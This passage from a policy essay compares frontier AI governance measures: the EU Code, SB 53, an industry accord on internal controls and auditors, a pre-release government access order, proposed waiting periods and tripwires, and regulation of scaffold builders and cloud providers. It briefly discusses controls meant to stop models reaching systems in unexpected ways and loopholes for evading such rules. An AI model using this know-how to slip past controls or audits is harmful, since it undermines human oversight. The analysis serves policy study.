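| What triggers a new assessment? | Release, trigger points the company chooses, and changes that undermine the last assessment | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Monitoring during training and deployment, with no interval |
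| How much elicitation? | At least state of the art, and matching what likely attackers could manage | No standard | No standard |
| What margin? | Required, but the company sets its size | None | None |
| Use inside the company? | Lighter tests during development | Yes, with regular summaries to the state | Controls begin in training |

The EU Code fits the evidence best. A signatory can define its trigger points by elapsed time, training compute, the tools a model can use or its inference budget. The safety margin has to allow for weak elicitation and for abilities that improve after the assessment. If new tools or a larger budget undermine the case that a released model is safe, the company must update its report to the EU's AI Office. It normally updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. But the Code lacks numbers, so one company could choose a margin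 of one month of progress and another ten, and the regulator would have to argue that one month was too little.

SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. A large developer must publish its own framework, describe its thresholds and how it assesses them, and then follow it. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Rules that apply only at release miss these risks, since a company can run a powerful model internally for months before selling it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of a company's revenue if it is large enough to face the strictest duties.

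A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to promise less. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy, and worries that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another for real decisions. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document in May to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. Anthropic gives an innocent reason for having two documents, which is that the law defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds while the company's policy uses the term more broadly. Still, anyone checking whether a company has kept its promises has to know which document contains them.

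The Accord goes further on checking whether safeguards work. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, assign an internal team to check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates the White House announced on 3 December for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

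| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will put internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim for a first board committee review |

The controls are meant to stop models from reaching digital systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could test that directly by trying to contact the outside world from inside a test network. After the break-ins of 2026, this is probably the most useful part of the Accord. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, so the six audits may measure different things.

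A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a classified benchmark will determine which models qualify. Keeping the benchmark secret should prevent developers from training on the questions. But the review comes before customers and attackers have built anything around the model. An inspection of Mythos Preview's early checkpoint, or of a good model in a poor scaffold, would have accurately described a system that soon stopped being the relevant one. SB 53's public report has the same weakness, because a developer must publish a new one when it substantially modifies the model, but not when someone else builds a new scaffold around it.

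### Tripwires and waiting periods

Proposals aimed at sudden gains try to settle the response in advance. Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called an ability a "tripwire" if it would require strong safeguards, however burdensome. One example was the ability to guide a non-expert through making a weapon of mass destruction. He paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest realistic test of that ability, such as having the AI guide an amateur through a safe task of similar difficulty. Companies would use cheaper tests to decide when to run the limit eval.

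This is close to the plan of running simple tests early and more intensive ones later, and company thresholds now work on much the same principle. Its weakness is that someone has to list each ability beforehand, and the simple tests have to give warning before a system could pass the limit eval. A sudden gain from fixing one weak step could take a system past both the simple tests and the limit eval in a single update.

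On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a requirement that safety keep up with capability. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains how they would work. Companies would assess the risks when they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, instead of waiting until launch. Regulators could block training, internal use or release. For an initial 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work, and a government agency could extend this period.

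The wait is meant to reduce the risk that a model speeds up research on its successor before anyone understands the model itself. A safety team that needs three months to strengthen its safeguards could just finish in 90 days, but not in 60. The wait would also let embedded evaluators test the model in several scaffolds while the company was already using it for other work.

The rule's effect depends on how "much more capable" is defined. Which models counted as big advances has depended on whether capability was measured by pretraining loss, benchmark indices or task length. A company could also avoid a wait by dividing a jump into smaller ones. If the rule applied to any model twice as capable as the last, three successive gains of 1.5 times would multiply to almost 3.4 times without triggering a wait. Measuring from the last model that completed a wait would close this loophole. Gains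 from a better scaffold around a model that had finished its wait would be harder to deal with, because there would be no new model for the rule to apply to.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, he argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of the requirements, and that the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's outline applies only to frontier companies, so this objection is weaker than it would be against a law covering all AI developers. It would be stronger if the frontier threshold stayed fixed while development costs fell, because the rules would then cover smaller and smaller companies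 each year.

Sacks prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Constantin (2026) reported that view in September in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, and noted that Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. One advantage of liability here is that it applies to the finished product, but it protects poorly against a catastrophe that no company could pay for or an attacker nobody can find.

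Others think the plan is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi supports the principles but doubts that a risk report would be hard for a hostile company to game. He adds that laboratories have not given embedded evaluators full employee access, partly to protect the laboratories' intellectual property.

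Anthropic has already applied some of this to itself. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had paused general release of new advanced models. A pause on release does little about risks from internal use, so the rules on training and internal use matter more.

### Rules beyond the model

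Most legal definitions of a powerful model depend on training compute, which adding a scaffold doesn't use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Toolformer made its large gains with fine-tuning that used about 0.1% of the original training compute, far below that threshold.

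This is the best argument for regulating more than model developers. One obvious candidate is the company that builds a product, which knows what passwords and tools the model can use and who its users are, while the model's developer may not. A second is the developer as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposed regulating a developer this way once its spending on AI research passes a certain level, so that a regulator could look at internal scaffolds and unreleased models without first deciding which model qualified. A third is the cloud provider. Lennart Heim and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), suggested that cloud providers could verify customers, keep records of large computing jobs and help to enforce rules.

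Each of these approaches has a practical problem. Thousands of firms build scaffolds, and a retry loop may take twenty lines of code. The hypothetical company's tests cost nearly $150,000 in computing alone, and a startup selling an invoice assistant could not afford to repeat them for every update. Sacks's point about small custom models is much stronger here than it was against Amodei. Regulating whole companies avoids this problem but misses a small group that builds a dangerous scaffold around a downloaded model.

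Cloud monitoring could help detect someone training a frontier model, because training takes an enormous amount of computing over months. It would be much worse at detecting an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, and a cloud provider that reported every customer who spent that much would report nearly everyone. To tell an attack from ordinary programming, the provider would have to examine what customers were doing, which raises privacy problems. An attacker could also avoid this monitoring by running a downloaded model on their own hardware.

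There are also reasons to wait before licensing scaffold builders. Models still explain most of the difference between systems in broad comparisons, nobody has an accepted way to measure what a scaffold adds, and a licence based on today's scaffolds could be out of date within months. These reasons don't excuse model developers from testing with good scaffolds or from testing again after release. For products, a regulator could start with permissions instead of capability scores, because the builder can describe permissions exactly even when nobody can predict what the next model will do with them. An assistant that can only read a calendar would need no special review, while one that can make payments, publish software or control industrial equipment would need tested limits on each of those powers.
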